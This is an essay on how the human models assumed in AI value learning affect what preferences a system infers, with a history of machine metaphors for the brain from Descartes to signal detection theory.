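# How computational pictures of the human mind shape what AI systems infer about human values

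## What value learning must assume about people

Value learning means inferring what people want or value from evidence such as their behaviour, choices or ratings, so that an AI system can act on it. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits the name "value learning problem" to the AI researcher Nate Soares. Researchers usually pursue value learning because people struggle to write down what they want in a form a machine can optimise. For example, nobody has a formula for considerate driving, though most passengers can recognise it.

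Much of the field describes the problem in terms from reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. A reward function assigns each situation or action a number for how good it is. A policy specifies what an agent does in every situation. An observer cannot see a person's reward function and sees their policy only one choice at a time. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from those choices to the reward function that would explain them.

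That backwards step needs an assumption about how a person's values produce the observed behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call it a behavioural model. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) use a plainer term, "human model", in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. Without a human model, a choice is not evidence of what a person values. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A system could predict almost perfectly when that person will next smoke and still be wrong about what the person values.

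Misspecification is a mismatch between the human model a learner assumes and how people behave. Skalse and Abate think we can never realistically expect a human model to be entirely free of it, except perhaps in narrow domains. Misspecification matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know what a demonstrator wants, but they point out that it matters less to an engineer who only wants a robot to copy the demonstration, since any reward function that produces good copying will do.

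### One visit to a café

Someone leaves the office and goes to a nearby café, passing up a better one further away. A learner sees this and considers two hypotheses, "values closeness" and "values quality", with equal prior odds. It updates by Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior odds by the ratio of the choice's probabilities under the two hypotheses.

Suppose people choose what they value 90% of the time. A person who values closeness then picks the near café with probability 0.9, and a person who values quality picks it with probability 0.1. Picking the near café is nine times as likely for someone who values closeness, so seeing a person pick it raises the probability that they value closeness from 50% to 90%.

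Now suppose habit makes people pick the near café 90% of the time whatever they value. Both hypotheses then give the choice a probability of 0.9, so the likelihood ratio is one to one. The same visit is now no evidence about what the person values, and the probability stays at 50%.

Watching for longer does not help. After ten visits in a row to the near café, the learner that ignores habit puts the odds for "values closeness" at about 3.5 billion to one, if it treats the visits as independent. The learner that allows for habit is still at even odds. If habit does explain the visits, each new visit makes the first learner more certain of something for which it has no evidence.

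The person may instead have promised to meet a friend at the near café. Neither of the learner's hypotheses includes that reason, but it must still divide all its probability between the two. Under the 90% assumption, it still assigns 90% to "values closeness", and may then repeatedly book the person lunch at places that are convenient but mediocre.

Evans and colleagues simulated a similar case, in which an agent chose where to eat. Over three episodes, the agent went to a doughnut shop twice and to a vegetarian café once. A learner with the ordinary human model inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise. Evans and colleagues then allowed for temptation by using a human model that gives disproportionate weight to rewards close at hand. Given the same three episodes, the learner with this model put the probability that the agent preferred the café at 0.59,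 slightly above even.

### A wrong number and a missing value

The learner makes two different errors in the café example. In the habit case, its model of the person uses 0.1 where it should use 0.9. In the promise case, the person acts on a value that the model cannot express, so no choice of numbers would fix the error.

Some numerical errors in a learner's assumptions do more harm than others. Suppose people choose what they value 60% of the time, but the learner assumes 90%. Over ten days, a person goes to the near café six times and the far one four times. Starting from even odds, the learner puts the odds that the person values closeness at 81 to one, when they should be 2.25 to one. The learner is far too confident, but it still favors the right conclusion.

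The same thing happens in the standard human model, the noisy-rational model, in which people choose better options more often but make random errors. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) describes this as optimal behaviour plus decision noise. The rationality parameter, β, sets how reliably the person picks the better option. Skalse and Abate proved that a learner with the wrong β still ranks all policies in the right order. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this is because a wrong level of randomness only rescales the inferred reward. Someone half as reliable as the learner assumes looks like someone who cares half as much about everything. This is harmless when a system compares one person's options, but less so when it weighs one person's wants against another's.

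Habit, by contrast, changes the probability under "values quality" but not under "values closeness", so it biases the comparison between them. Skalse and Abate found that β is the only thing a noisy-rational learner can get wrong and still be guaranteed to recover the full ranking. A learner that only has to identify the best policy can also handle anyone who takes the best action more often than any other. The habitual café-goer who values quality doesn't meet even that condition. Neither does a person whose discount rate, the weight given to later rewards, differs from the one the learner assumes. Skalse and Abate call this last result "quite surprising", because researchers often pick the discount rate more or less arbitrarily.

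Simulations support the same conclusion. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared learners given a correct model of a simulated person's irrationality with learners that treated everyone as noisy-rational. Using the wrong model of the person harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself did. In one grid world, a short-sighted agent heads for a nearby reward because a larger one lies beyond its planning horizon. A learner that assumes noisy rationality infers from this path that the far reward cannot be much better.

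It is less clear whether *small* mistakes in a human model are dangerous. Hong and colleagues proved that in tasks with continuous actions, for any set of demonstrations, there is a possible person who differs arbitrarily little from the assumed model but whose true reward function is far from the inferred one. This person is contrived, because they deviate from the model at exactly the actions the learner observed. Hong and colleagues also proved that under a smoothness condition, the expected error in the reward is at most proportional to the average error in the human model. Roughly, the condition rules out people whose liking for an option falls and then rises again as its reward increases. In their tests, which included real people's play in a lunar-landing game, small modelling errors did not produce large reward errors. These results justify their optimism about the sort of person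 they tested, but they also give a simple navigation problem in which the condition fails.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a person pushing a robot arm down because they want it to carry cups close to the table. The robot's list of things a person might care about does not include distance from the table, so it can't infer why they pushed. Keeping track of uncertainty doesn't solve this, because the robot only estimates which item on its list is most probable, not whether the right item is on the list.

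Bobu and colleagues' remedy is to have the robot estimate β along with the objective. If every hypothesis can explain the push only by treating the person as erratic, a low β indicates that something is missing. This is a good idea, but they acknowledge that a listed hypothesis sometimes explains the input fairly well by accident, so the missing value passes for slight noise. The café case is worse because "values closeness" explains the visit well, so β stays high and doesn't reveal the problem. If the friend suggested a different café each week, the person would begin to look erratic, and the learner would then have to work out whether the person was choosing carelessly or being loyal to a friend.

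A designer could add "keeps promises" to the list. *The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a version of the objection that is harder to answer, against systems that treat a person's utility function (in effect, the reward function) as unknown and learn about it by interaction. Such a system is uncertain about which utility function the person has, but it assumes that a utility function is the right way to represent the person's values.

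### Metaphor, model and theory

Anyone who writes a human model has some picture of what people are like. One kind is the computational self-image, in which people see themselves as a kind of computer, program, optimiser or language model. People can express such a picture by saying "the mind is a computer", but they can use that sentence in three quite different ways.

A computational picture of the mind can be a metaphor, which describes one thing in the vocabulary of another. A tired person who says "I can't process this now" is not making a testable prediction. Metaphors can be apt or misleading, and they affect what people notice.

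A model is a simplified stand-in that gives definite answers, and it can be useful even when everyone involved knows it is false. Bobu and colleagues adopt the noisy-rational formula as "a useful modeling choice", which does not commit them to the claim that people compute exponentials when they make choices. The test of such a model is whether the inferences drawn with it are correct.

A theory of mind here means a claim about what happens when people think, not the everyday ability to work out what others believe and want, which psychologists call by the same name. Computationalism is one such theory. Capraro (2026), in *LLMorphism*, describes it as the thesis that cognition is information processing, classically the manipulation of symbols by formal rules. Capraro distinguishes it from LLMorphism, his name for the biased belief that human thought works like a large language model. The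 bias lies in inferring that we must think as these systems do because they produce language like ours, even though similar output does not show that the underlying processes are similar. A computationalist can reject LLMorphism entirely. Capraro also grants that people, like language models, predict, imitate and recombine what they have learned.

It is easy to slide from a handy metaphor to a formula, and from the formula to a belief about human nature, but each step needs its own support. It is also easy to mistake a model's origin for evidence against it. The noisy-rational model is also called Boltzmann rationality, after a distribution in statistical mechanics, but that origin is not evidence of how well or badly it fits the way people choose. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues against the fit by citing psychological experiments, which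 show that people are swayed by how a choice is framed and are more sensitive to losses than to gains. It also mentions that marketing researchers commonly use a different and equally intuitive model of noisy choice. The field could therefore have started from another formula, but this doesn't settle whether the one it chose is any good.

### How a self-image could reach the inferred values

Computational pictures of the mind shape value learning partly through researchers, who build them into the learner's model of people. A researcher who assumes that customers choose what they value 90% of the time has left out habit before the learner observes any customers. That assumption shapes what the learner infers about them even if they have never heard of it. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, inverse reinforcement learning took from rational choice theory in economics the assumption that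 people approximately maximise a single quantity. This is good evidence that the assumption came from a theory, but weaker evidence that it reflects how researchers see themselves, since a researcher can use an optimising formula for convenience without feeling like an optimiser.

Computational pictures of the mind can also affect what a system infers by influencing the people it observes, who may act and answer to match how they see themselves. Suppose the café-goer has come to think of herself as an efficient machine and picks the near café for that reason. She may now really care more about saving minutes, in which case the inference that she values closeness is correct, or she may be living up to an image and would rather have the better coffee. The visit looks the same either way, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that even a preference for simpler human models cannot always settle such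 questions from behaviour.

*Portraying Humans as Machines to Promote Health* (Weihrauch and Huang, 2021) gives direct experimental evidence that machine imagery can change choices. In one experiment, 300 British adults saw a digestive system drawn as a machine, a digestive system drawn as organs, or a map. They then chose three snacks, with a lottery for coupons to make the choice real. Among people confident in their ability to eat well, those who saw the machine chose snacks totalling about 475 calories, against 551 for those who saw the map. Among people with little such confidence, those who saw the machine chose more calories, 590 against 538. Weihrauch and Huang suggest that the machine picture makes people feel expected to choose food rationally, which some feel able to do and others rebel against. In a second experiment, they told Dutch students at random that they were good or bad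 at healthy eating, and found only the harmful effect, among those told they were bad at it.

The result poses a problem for value learning because the same image pushed different people in opposite directions, so a learner could not correct for it with a single adjustment. However, the images showed bodies and faces rather than minds as computers, and a choice of snacks is very different from a person's values.

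People can also learn to answer by the formula that an algorithm assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught volunteers the scoring rules of a delivery game and asked which of two routes they preferred. They trained some volunteers to compare the points each route collected, and others to judge how far each route fell short of the best possible play, a quantity called regret. Both groups moved towards the formula they had learned. The points training carried over to a new game with different rules, but the regret training did not, perhaps because it had tired people.

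The aim was to reduce misspecification by changing the people rather than the formula, while keeping the volunteers' underlying reward function fixed. Better conformity did not always improve inference. Regret training more often led to a learned reward function that produced near-optimal play. Points training gave comparatively poor results, even though those volunteers had also conformed.

People's beliefs about a machine, like their beliefs about themselves, can change how they behave. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, ran twelve studies with 13,342 participants and found that people present themselves as more analytical when they think an AI is assessing them. In one study, participants rated how analytically they approach tasks at 5.85 out of 7 for an AI assessor and 5.60 for a human one. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences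 of AI training on human decision-making*, had people accept or reject proposed splits of money. Those who knew that their answers would train an AI changed their choices to teach it fairness. They continued to do so in a later session, even after the researchers told them that their answers would no longer train an AI. Asking permission may not avoid this problem, since Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) warn in *Opting In?* that telling people about AI training may itself change the behaviour being collected.

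Common models of people don't account well for such shifts. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) observes that earlier attempts to model human feedback more accurately assumed that a person's policy stays fixed over time. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the standard method for training AI systems on people's ratings treats disagreement between raters as noise around one fixed preference function. If a rater starts to answer differently because of a new idea about machines or about herself, this method can only treat the change as noise or as a preference.

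No one knows whether seeing oneself as a language model has any such effect. Capraro hypothesizes that this belief will matter in work, education and medicine, but says there is no direct evidence yet of how common it is or what effects it has.

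## Pumps, telegraphs and telephone exchanges as pictures of the brain, 1660s to 1950s

People compared the brain to machines long before they had computers. Malik (2020), in *Minding the Metaphors*, summarises the history in the zoologist Matthew Cobb's *The Idea of the Brain*. In every age, people have understood the brain largely through metaphors, usually taken from the most exciting technology of the day. Cobb thinks these metaphors lead to discoveries, but that each is partial and eventually limits understanding more than it helps.

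Enough time has passed to tell which parts of the older metaphors were right. Most were about how signals travel through the body, but the one closest to value learning was about what people need.

### Nerves as water pipes

For about 1,500 years, physicians thought "animal spirits" moved the body by travelling down hollow nerves, but they never made clear what these spirits were. In the early 1630s, the philosopher René Descartes proposed that the spirits behaved like a liquid or a gas, and that nerves worked like the pipes that drove the moving statues in royal gardens. This let him describe a reflex step by step. In his account, a fire near the foot jolts the skin, which tugs a thread inside the nerve. The thread opens a pore in the brain, and spirits flow through it and down the nerve to the muscles that pull the foot away.

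Descartes was wrong about nearly all of this, but his proposal was a big improvement. It meant behaviour had physical causes, which people could investigate in animals as well as in themselves. It was also specific enough to test. If a muscle contracts because fluid flows into it from the brain, a muscle disconnected from the brain should not contract, and a contracting muscle should swell.

Jan Swammerdam, a young Dutch naturalist, tested both predictions in the 1660s. He stroked the cut nerves of a dying frog with a scalpel, and the muscles contracted even though they were no longer connected to the brain. He also sealed a frog muscle in an airtight syringe with a drop of water in its narrow tip. If the muscle swelled, it would push the drop outwards.

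When Swammerdam used a thigh muscle, the drop hardly moved. When he used a whole heart, it moved inwards at each beat, as though the heart had shrunk. Swammerdam trusted the heart result and explained away the other, because he thought the thigh muscle could not work normally without a blood supply. But the thigh muscle result was the correct one, since muscles don't change volume when they contract. The heart had probably squeezed some air trapped inside it. Both results still contradicted Descartes, because the drop did not move outwards in either case.

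People who thought of nerves as pipes would have found it hard to imagine a nerve working without anything flowing through it. Swammerdam concluded that irritating a nerve was enough to move a muscle, but the best comparison he could find was a vibration running along a plank of wood. Without a better account, people were slow to give up the idea of animal spirits, and in 1730 the physician Herman Boerhaave was still dismissing Swammerdam's case against them. Electricity eventually replaced animal spirits in explanations of the nerves, after Luigi Galvani used it to make frog muscles contract in the late eighteenth century. Cobb (2021) points out in *A Brief History of Wires in the Brain* that electrical words such as "current" and "flow" still partly preserved the comparison with water.

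### Taking the machine apart

Nicolas Steno, a Danish anatomist and a friend of Swammerdam's, checked Descartes's account of the brain itself. Descartes thought that the pineal gland, a small structure deep in the brain, tilted to direct the spirits one way or another, and he explained perception, memory and attention by this movement. In a lecture in Paris in 1665, Steno argued from his dissections that the gland could not tilt without breaking away from its surroundings, that it did not sit in the middle of the brain's cavities, and that no arteries surrounded it (Andrault, 2018, *Human Brain and Human Mind*).

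Steno nevertheless thought the brain was a machine. He said that people can learn how a machine works only by having its maker explain it or by taking it apart and studying what the pieces do separately and together. For the brain, only the second was possible. Opening the skull by force damaged the soft tissue inside, so he suggested inventing a rotating saw and a liquid that would dissolve bone.

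Comparing the brain to a machine led people to opposite conclusions about how to study it. In *Anatomy, Mechanism and Anthropology*, Andrault (2016) contrasts Steno with Louis de La Forge, a follower of Descartes. La Forge pointed out that anyone can see the wheels of a clock, but the parts that run the brain are invisible. He concluded that researchers had to guess at the hidden parts and could not refute a guess just by dissecting a brain.

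Steno had the stronger argument. He complained that people watched what a machine did, thought up a mechanism that would do the same, and announced that they had found the real one, when several mechanisms could produce the same movements. He admired Descartes's treatise as a description of an ingenious imaginary machine, and objected only when people took it for a theory of how the human body works. Value learning has the same problem, since a person might visit the same café ten times out of either habit or preference.

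Researchers still follow Steno's advice. In 1986, a team published a cell-by-cell map of a tiny worm's nervous system. But knowing the parts and their connections is not enough to explain what a nervous system does. According to Cobb, about 30 neurons in a lobster's stomach form a circuit that can produce radically different behaviours, and very different circuits can produce the same behaviour. The philosopher Gottfried Leibniz had made a more general objection in the early eighteenth century. He imagined walking around inside a thinking machine the size of a mill and seeing parts pushing one another, but nothing that explained a perception.

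### Telegraph wires and the cable equation

Electric telegraphs came into commercial use in the 1840s, and people soon compared them with nerves. *The Telegraphic Body*, a study of nineteenth-century medicine and culture, describes a metaphor that ran both ways, with nerves as the body's cables and cables as society's nerves. Cowles (2020), in *Peak Brain*, draws a similar lesson from Cobb's book, that new machines influence theories of the brain but ideas about minds and brains also influence the machines.

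Some people took the comparison between nerves and telegraphs literally. The inventor Alfred Smee wrote in 1850 that animals "really have electro-telegraphic communication" in their nerves. The German physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz used the comparison more productively, as an analogy. In 1863 he observed that a telegraph wire can ring a bell, explode a mine or move a magnet, depending on what is attached to its end. He argued that nerves likewise all carry the same kind of signal, and that sights differ from sounds because the brain interprets the signals differently. His teacher, Johannes Müller, had thought that different nerves had different energies.

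Around 1850, Helmholtz had also measured how fast nerve signals travel. He used a frog's leg muscle with its nerve attached, a preparation Swammerdam had pioneered. He stimulated the nerve close to the muscle, then further away, and timed how much later the muscle twitched. Dividing the extra distance by the extra time gave a speed of roughly 30 metres per second. At that speed, a signal takes about a twentieth of a second to travel a metre and a half. The telegraph metaphor appealed partly because nerves and telegraphs both seemed to work almost instantly, so Helmholtz's own measurement counted against the metaphor.

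The mathematics of telegraphy turned out to be more useful than the metaphor. In the 1850s, the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, worked out how a signal spreads along an undersea cable. *Using Metaphors to Understand the Brain*, a set of lecture slides on the philosophy of neuroscience, notes that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley borrowed the mathematics of signals in wires a century later to model nerve impulses. For a cable or nerve fibre that leaks, the basic equation is:

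λ² ∂²V/∂x² = τ ∂V/∂t + V

Here V is the voltage at distance x along the fibre and at time t. The length λ sets how far a voltage spreads before it leaks away, and τ sets how quickly the fibre responds. If one end of a long fibre is held at a steady voltage V₀, the equation gives V = V₀e^(−x/λ) further along. If λ is 5 millimetres, the voltage falls to 37% of V₀ after 5 millimetres, and to less than one part in 20,000 of V₀ after 5 centimetres.

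A nerve that was only a leaky cable could therefore never carry a signal from the foot to the spine. Hodgkin and Huxley explained how a nerve keeps the signal going. When the voltage across its outer membrane rises far enough, the membrane lets in charged particles, which boost the voltage and trigger the next stretch of fibre, so the signal arrives at full strength. The cable equation still describes how voltage spreads from one stretch of membrane to the next. Although the equation came from telegraph engineering, it fits nerves because a nerve fibre is also a leaky conductor.

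The telegraph was a worse guide to what the whole brain does. The Spanish anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal used it to describe a single neuron, with separate parts for receiving, transmitting and distributing currents. But in 1894 he objected that a network of telegraph wires is rigid, whereas people can improve their brains through mental exercise. *Talks with Dr. Mandeville*, which appeared in the popular health magazine *Hall's Journal of Health* in 1892, points out another problem. A telegraph office delivers the same message it receives, but when a hot spoon touches someone's hand, the incoming message is about heat and the outgoing one makes the hand jump. Something has to turn the first message into the second, which a telegraph wire doesn't do.

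### The telephone exchange

People replaced the telegraph with a newer machine that fitted the brain better, the telephone exchange, although no experiment had refuted the telegraph picture as Swammerdam's had refuted Descartes. An exchange can connect a caller to many different lines, so it partly met Cajal's objection about fixed wires. The French philosopher Henri Bergson thought the brain was "no more than a kind of central telephonic exchange", whose job was to put calls through or make them wait.

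Comparing the brain to a telephone exchange usefully encouraged researchers to ask which neurons connect to which. Telephone engineers were drawing wiring diagrams by the end of the nineteenth century, and in 1922 the psychologist Leonard Troland called for a wiring diagram of the human visual system. By 1970 Eric Kandel had traced the connections behind a simple reflex in a sea slug, and he used diagrams of the circuit to explain how its parts worked together.

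The brain is active even when nothing outside prompts it, unlike a telephone exchange, which does nothing until somebody rings. If the brain were an exchange, everything a person does would be a response to something outside, and the brain would go quiet in a quiet room. But in 1929 Hans Berger published recordings of electrical rhythms from people resting with their eyes closed. The assumption that a resting brain is quiet lingered even among people who preferred other metaphors. In 1942 the physiologist Charles Sherrington compared the waking brain to an "enchanted loom" of flashing shuttles, but he pictured the sleeping cortex as almost dark, when the brain is much more active during sleep than he realised.

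Cobb adds that telephone switchboards do not contain even simple feedback loops, in which a signal returns to affect what produced it. That makes it hard to explain how a thought could continue without new input. Someone who hums a tune in an empty room, or gets up to look for something interesting to do, is not obviously responding to anything. A learner that modeled people as switchboards would look for an outside trigger for each act and might never infer that the person wanted to do it.

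According to Cobb, quoted in Undark's review of *The Idea of the Brain*, the telephone picture lost favour as biologists found that the brain's switches did not work like electrical ones. The evidence was "outstripping the dominant technological metaphor". By the 1950s the computer had become the favourite comparison, but in 2014 the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene still described consciousness as information circulating in a "dense switchboard" of neurons.

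### Anger as pressure

While physiologists moved from water to electricity, the water picture survived in theories of motivation. *Does Venting Anger Feed or Extinguish the Flame?* (Bushman, 2002) traces one version to Sigmund Freud and Josef Breuer, who wrote in the 1890s about treating hysteria by discharging the emotions attached to a trauma. In what psychologists call the hydraulic model, frustration produces anger, which builds up inside a person like fluid in a closed container. According to the model, people who bottle up their anger will eventually explode, but they can prevent this by letting it out a little at a time, a release called catharsis.

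The Austrian biologist Konrad Lorenz gave a similar account of animals in 1950. He pictured a tank that steadily fills with the energy for one kind of behaviour. A spring holds the valve shut, and the right stimulus helps to open it. If enough energy builds up, the valve opens by itself. This explained why animals sometimes act without any stimulus, which the telephone exchange model could not explain. Lorenz had a tame starling that went through all the motions of catching flies when there were no flies. In *On Aggression* (1963), he applied the idea to people and recommended sport as a safe outlet.

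The hydraulic model is a human model in the same sense as the noisy-rational one, because it links a hidden quantity, pressure, to what an observer can see. Suppose a man gets an insulting email and kicks a bin. A learner using the hydraulic model would infer that he needed to discharge his anger. If it were designed to help, it might suggest a punching bag.

Most people are calmer an hour after an insult whatever they do, so the man's calm an hour after hitting the bag is no evidence that hitting it helped. A learner that only watches people who vent can go on mistaking this recovery for proof that venting works forever. To find out whether venting helps, it would need to compare them with similar people who got the same insult and did not hit anything.

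Bushman ran this comparison with 600 American college students, half men and half women. Each student wrote a short essay on abortion and got it back with terrible marks and a note calling it one of the worst essays the reader had seen. The marks and note supposedly came from another student, who did not exist. Bushman randomly assigned the students to three groups of 200. One group hit a 70-pound punching bag for as long as they liked while thinking about their critic and looking at a photo said to be of that person. This is close to what some self-help books recommend. A second group hit the bag while thinking about getting fit and looking at a photo of someone exercising. The control group sat quietly for two minutes.

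Bushman measured anger by having students rate how well 15 words, such as "furious", described their mood on a scale from 1 to 5. To measure aggression, he had them play a reaction-time game against the critic, in which the winner of a round could blast the loser with noise. The students chose how loud the noise was and how long it lasted. The averages were:

| What the students did | Anger (from 15 to 75) | Aggression (overall average is about 0) |
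|---|---|---|
| Sat quietly | 26.25 | −0.21 |
| Hit the bag and thought about fitness | 27.32 | 0.01 |
| Hit the bag and thought about the critic | 29.78 | 0.21 |

The students who hit the bag while thinking about their critic were angrier and more aggressive than those who sat quietly, by about 0.3 standard deviations on each measure. The hydraulic model predicts the opposite. Hitting the bag did not improve people's mood either. Bushman concludes that venting anger makes it worse.

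That comparison is too strong, because the experiment is better evidence about brooding than about hitting. No group thought about the critic without hitting anything, so the thoughts alone may have caused the extra anger. The students who hit the bag while thinking about fitness did not differ significantly on either measure from those who sat quietly. They also hit the bag more often than the students who thought about their critic, 128 times against 112 on average, and ended up less angry. Still, if the hydraulic model were right, hitting the bag would have made students less angry than doing nothing, and it did not do so in either group.

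A defender of Freud could also object that a punching bag is not the person who caused the anger, since Breuer and Freud gave revenge as an example of an adequate release. In a 1977 review cited by Bushman, Russell Geen and Michael Quanty concluded that venting can lower physical arousal if people direct it at whoever provoked them and do not expect retaliation. But they also concluded that venting does not make people less aggressive, and may make them more so.

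The students' preferences also show a problem with inferring needs from choices. Bushman first asked them to rate ten activities, including solitaire and watching a comedy. Only 6% of men and 1% of women made the punching bag their first choice. The others agreed to hit it when the experimenter asked. Afterwards, men rated their enjoyment at 6.1 out of 10 and women at 5.0. A learner could easily take their agreement and moderate enjoyment as signs that hitting the bag met a need.

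The experiment tracked students at one university for a few minutes. Kjærvik and Bushman (2024), in *A meta-analytic review of anger management activities that increase or decrease arousal*, combined 154 studies with 10,189 participants. They compared activities that calm the body, such as meditation and deep breathing, with activities that excite it, such as jogging and hitting things. Calming activities reduced anger and aggression by an average of 0.63 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.82). Exciting activities had almost no average effect, a reduction of 0.02, with an interval from a reduction of 0.13 to an increase of 0.09.

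If anger were pressure that needed an outlet, exciting activities should have reduced it much more than they did. Punching or kicking an object reduced anger by 0.13 on average, but the interval included zero. The gasoline comparison also seems exaggerated, since hitting things does not seem to raise or lower anger much.

Ball games reduced anger by 0.36, which fits Lorenz's advice about sport, but jogging increased it by 0.71. It is hard to see why kicking a football would release pressure when running does not. Kjærvik and Bushman suggest that ball games help because they involve play, and that jogging may be boring or frustrating. Both explanations are guesses. The ball-game figure is also based on only seven results.

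The evidence for calming down is weaker than it looks from the headline number. The effects varied greatly between studies, and very few researchers had registered their plans in advance. Calming activities reduced anger by 0.68 when participants rated themselves, but by only 0.10 when other people rated them, which was not statistically significant. Some participants may have reported the effect they thought a relaxation course was supposed to have.

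There is also little evidence about people who are angry at the time. Only 18 of the results for calming activities came from participants the researchers had provoked. The average reduction among them was 0.22, and the interval just reached zero. Kjærvik and Bushman nevertheless write that calming activities worked even in provoked participants, which is a stronger claim than their results support.

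The results only partly supported their own theory, that anger combines physical arousal with an interpretation of its cause. They expected exciting activities to make people angrier, but on average these activities made no difference. The theory fits the results better than the hydraulic model does, because calming activities seem to reduce anger, but it doesn't explain why football and jogging should have opposite effects.

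The hydraulic model of anger was a respectable scientific idea because researchers could derive a clear prediction from it and test it, as Swammerdam did with Descartes's account of the nerves. But the prediction was wrong, and unlike Descartes's error, this one was about what people need. An AI system that relied on the model would keep suggesting that angry people hit something, when many of them would be better off sitting quietly for a few minutes.

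## Statistics and computers become theories of mind, 1954 to 1980

People compared the brain with pipes, telegraphs and telephone exchanges because those machines were familiar. In the 1950s, psychologists began to compare the mind with the tools of their own research. Gerd Gigerenzer (1991), in *From Tools to Theories*, calls this pattern the tools-to-theories heuristic. In its discovery step, a scientist gets the idea for a new theory from a tool that scientists use regularly. In its acceptance step, other scientists accept the theory more readily if they use the tool too.

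This is narrower than the claim that every age compares the mind with its latest technology. Holograms were exciting too, but psychologists didn't analyse data with them, and Gigerenzer suggests that this may partly explain why computers did better as a picture of the mind. Many research tools never became theories. *¿Herramientas=teorías=datos?* (Gigerenzer and Sturm, 2011) mentions the weights that early experimenters asked people to lift and modern brain scanners.

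In *Ninety Years of Mental Metaphors*, Gentner and Grudin examined metaphors for the mind in one leading journal, *Psychological Review*. They found that comparisons with spaces and living beings were common in the early years and later declined. This doesn't show that research tools caused the change. Gigerenzer's evidence that they did comes mainly from statistical tests and computers.

Experimental psychologists took little interest in statistical tests before 1940. By 1955, more than 80% of the experimental articles in leading journals used them to justify their conclusions, and editors came to require them. Over the next few decades, psychologists proposed that people unconsciously run such tests when they hear a faint sound, recognise a face or work out why something happened.

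### Hearing as a statistical test

Psychologists had explained perception by thresholds since the early nineteenth century. On this view, a person hears a tone if its effect on the nervous system exceeds a fixed level, and notices a difference between two tones if it is big enough. The psychologist Edward Titchener took these just-noticeable differences to be the elements of the mind and counted about 44,000 of them.

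Tanner and Swets (1954), in *A decision-making theory of visual detection*, explained detection as a decision rather than the crossing of a sensory threshold. Their theory, now called signal detection theory, has the same form as a method that the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson had devised for choosing between two hypotheses. A researcher using that method calculates how probable the data would be under each hypothesis, and sets a cutoff after weighing how serious each of the two possible mistakes would be. In signal detection theory, a listener decides whether there is only noise or a signal in the noise. Reporting a signal that isn't there is a false alarm, and failing to report a real one is a miss.

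Tanner (1961), in *Physiological Implications of Psychophysical Data*, gives the mathematics. The listener must pick a set A of inputs that will count as a "yes". The best choice of A maximises

P(A given signal) − W × P(A given noise)

where W sets how heavily false alarms count. An input x adds to this total only if its probability under "signal" is at least W times its probability under "noise". The ideal listener therefore needs to know just one thing about x, the ratio of those two probabilities, and says yes whenever the ratio is W or more. Tanner drew this listener as a pair of computers, one to calculate the ratio and one to compare it with the criterion.

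Suppose two parents take turns listening to a crackling baby monitor. Ana gets up for 84% of real cries and 16% of the crackles that resemble a cry. Ben gets up for 98% of the cries and 50% of the crackles. If cries and these crackles are equally common, Ana is right 84% of the time and Ben 74%, so Ana seems to hear better. But an experimenter who played only real cries would conclude that Ben hears better.

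A third answer, from signal detection theory, is that Ana and Ben hear equally well. Suppose that for both of them, crackles produce impressions that vary around 0 in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and cries produce impressions that vary around 2 in the same way. The theory then predicts Ana's figures for someone who gets up whenever the impression exceeds 1, and Ben's for someone who gets up whenever it exceeds 0.

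They may differ in what they care about. Ben gets up at an impression of 0, even though it is about 7.4 times as likely to come from a crackle as from a cry. If he thinks cries and crackles are equally common, he is acting as though missing a cry were 7.4 times as bad as getting up for nothing. But he would act the same way if he minded both mistakes equally and thought cries were 7.4 times as common as crackles. A learner that saw only his trips down the hall could not tell whether he was more worried about missing a cry or expected more cries.

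Tanner and Swets's theory improves on the threshold as a model of humans because it separates what people can perceive from what they want. It also required data on both false alarms and misses. Earlier researchers had generally measured only one kind of error, and as far as Gigerenzer can tell, recording both was uncommon before psychologists adopted statistical tests. New findings did not prompt the theory. Tanner and Swets admitted that it "appears to be inconsistent with the large quantity of existing data", and went on to criticise the form of those data.

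The theory also introduced an assumption about motives. In two experiments reported in *The human use of information*, also from 1954, Tanner and Swets found that observers tended towards the behaviour that maximises expected gain. They were thus judging perception by the standard economists used to judge choices.

The theory taken from statistics did not fit all the experimental results. An ideal listener knows exactly what the tone will sound like and when it will come, but people remember such things imperfectly. Tanner tried to describe this imperfection with a single number for each listener, but no single number gave a curve that fit real listeners' results. "The concept is far too simple", Tanner wrote. Tanner and his colleagues then gave people less to remember, first by playing a steady tone of the same pitch in the background, and later by sounding a loud tone at the exact moment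 when the faint one might occur. The results changed shape in a way that supported the idea of imperfect memory, though the team had to assume some extra noise in the listener to account for them. Tanner still warned physiologists that "memory" was part of the model and that they should not expect to find it in the data.

Gigerenzer slightly oversimplifies how the theory began, because the tool that inspired Tanner was an engineer's detector at least as much as a psychologist's significance test. *Statistical Decision Theory* traces its way of classifying right and wrong answers to the Second World War, when crews had to decide whether to attack a possible enemy submarine. According to Acoustics Today (2021), Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall worked out the mathematics of ideal detectors in the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan, and Tanner applied it to human perception.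 Gigerenzer is still right that the tool was statistical, since Tanner describes the general model as that of "testing statistical hypotheses".

Part of signal detection theory was also much older. *Rediscovering the Past* credits Gustav Fechner, a nineteenth-century founder of experimental psychology, with first using the bell curve of measurement error to explain how people tell things apart. The later theory added the listener's bias towards one answer or the other.

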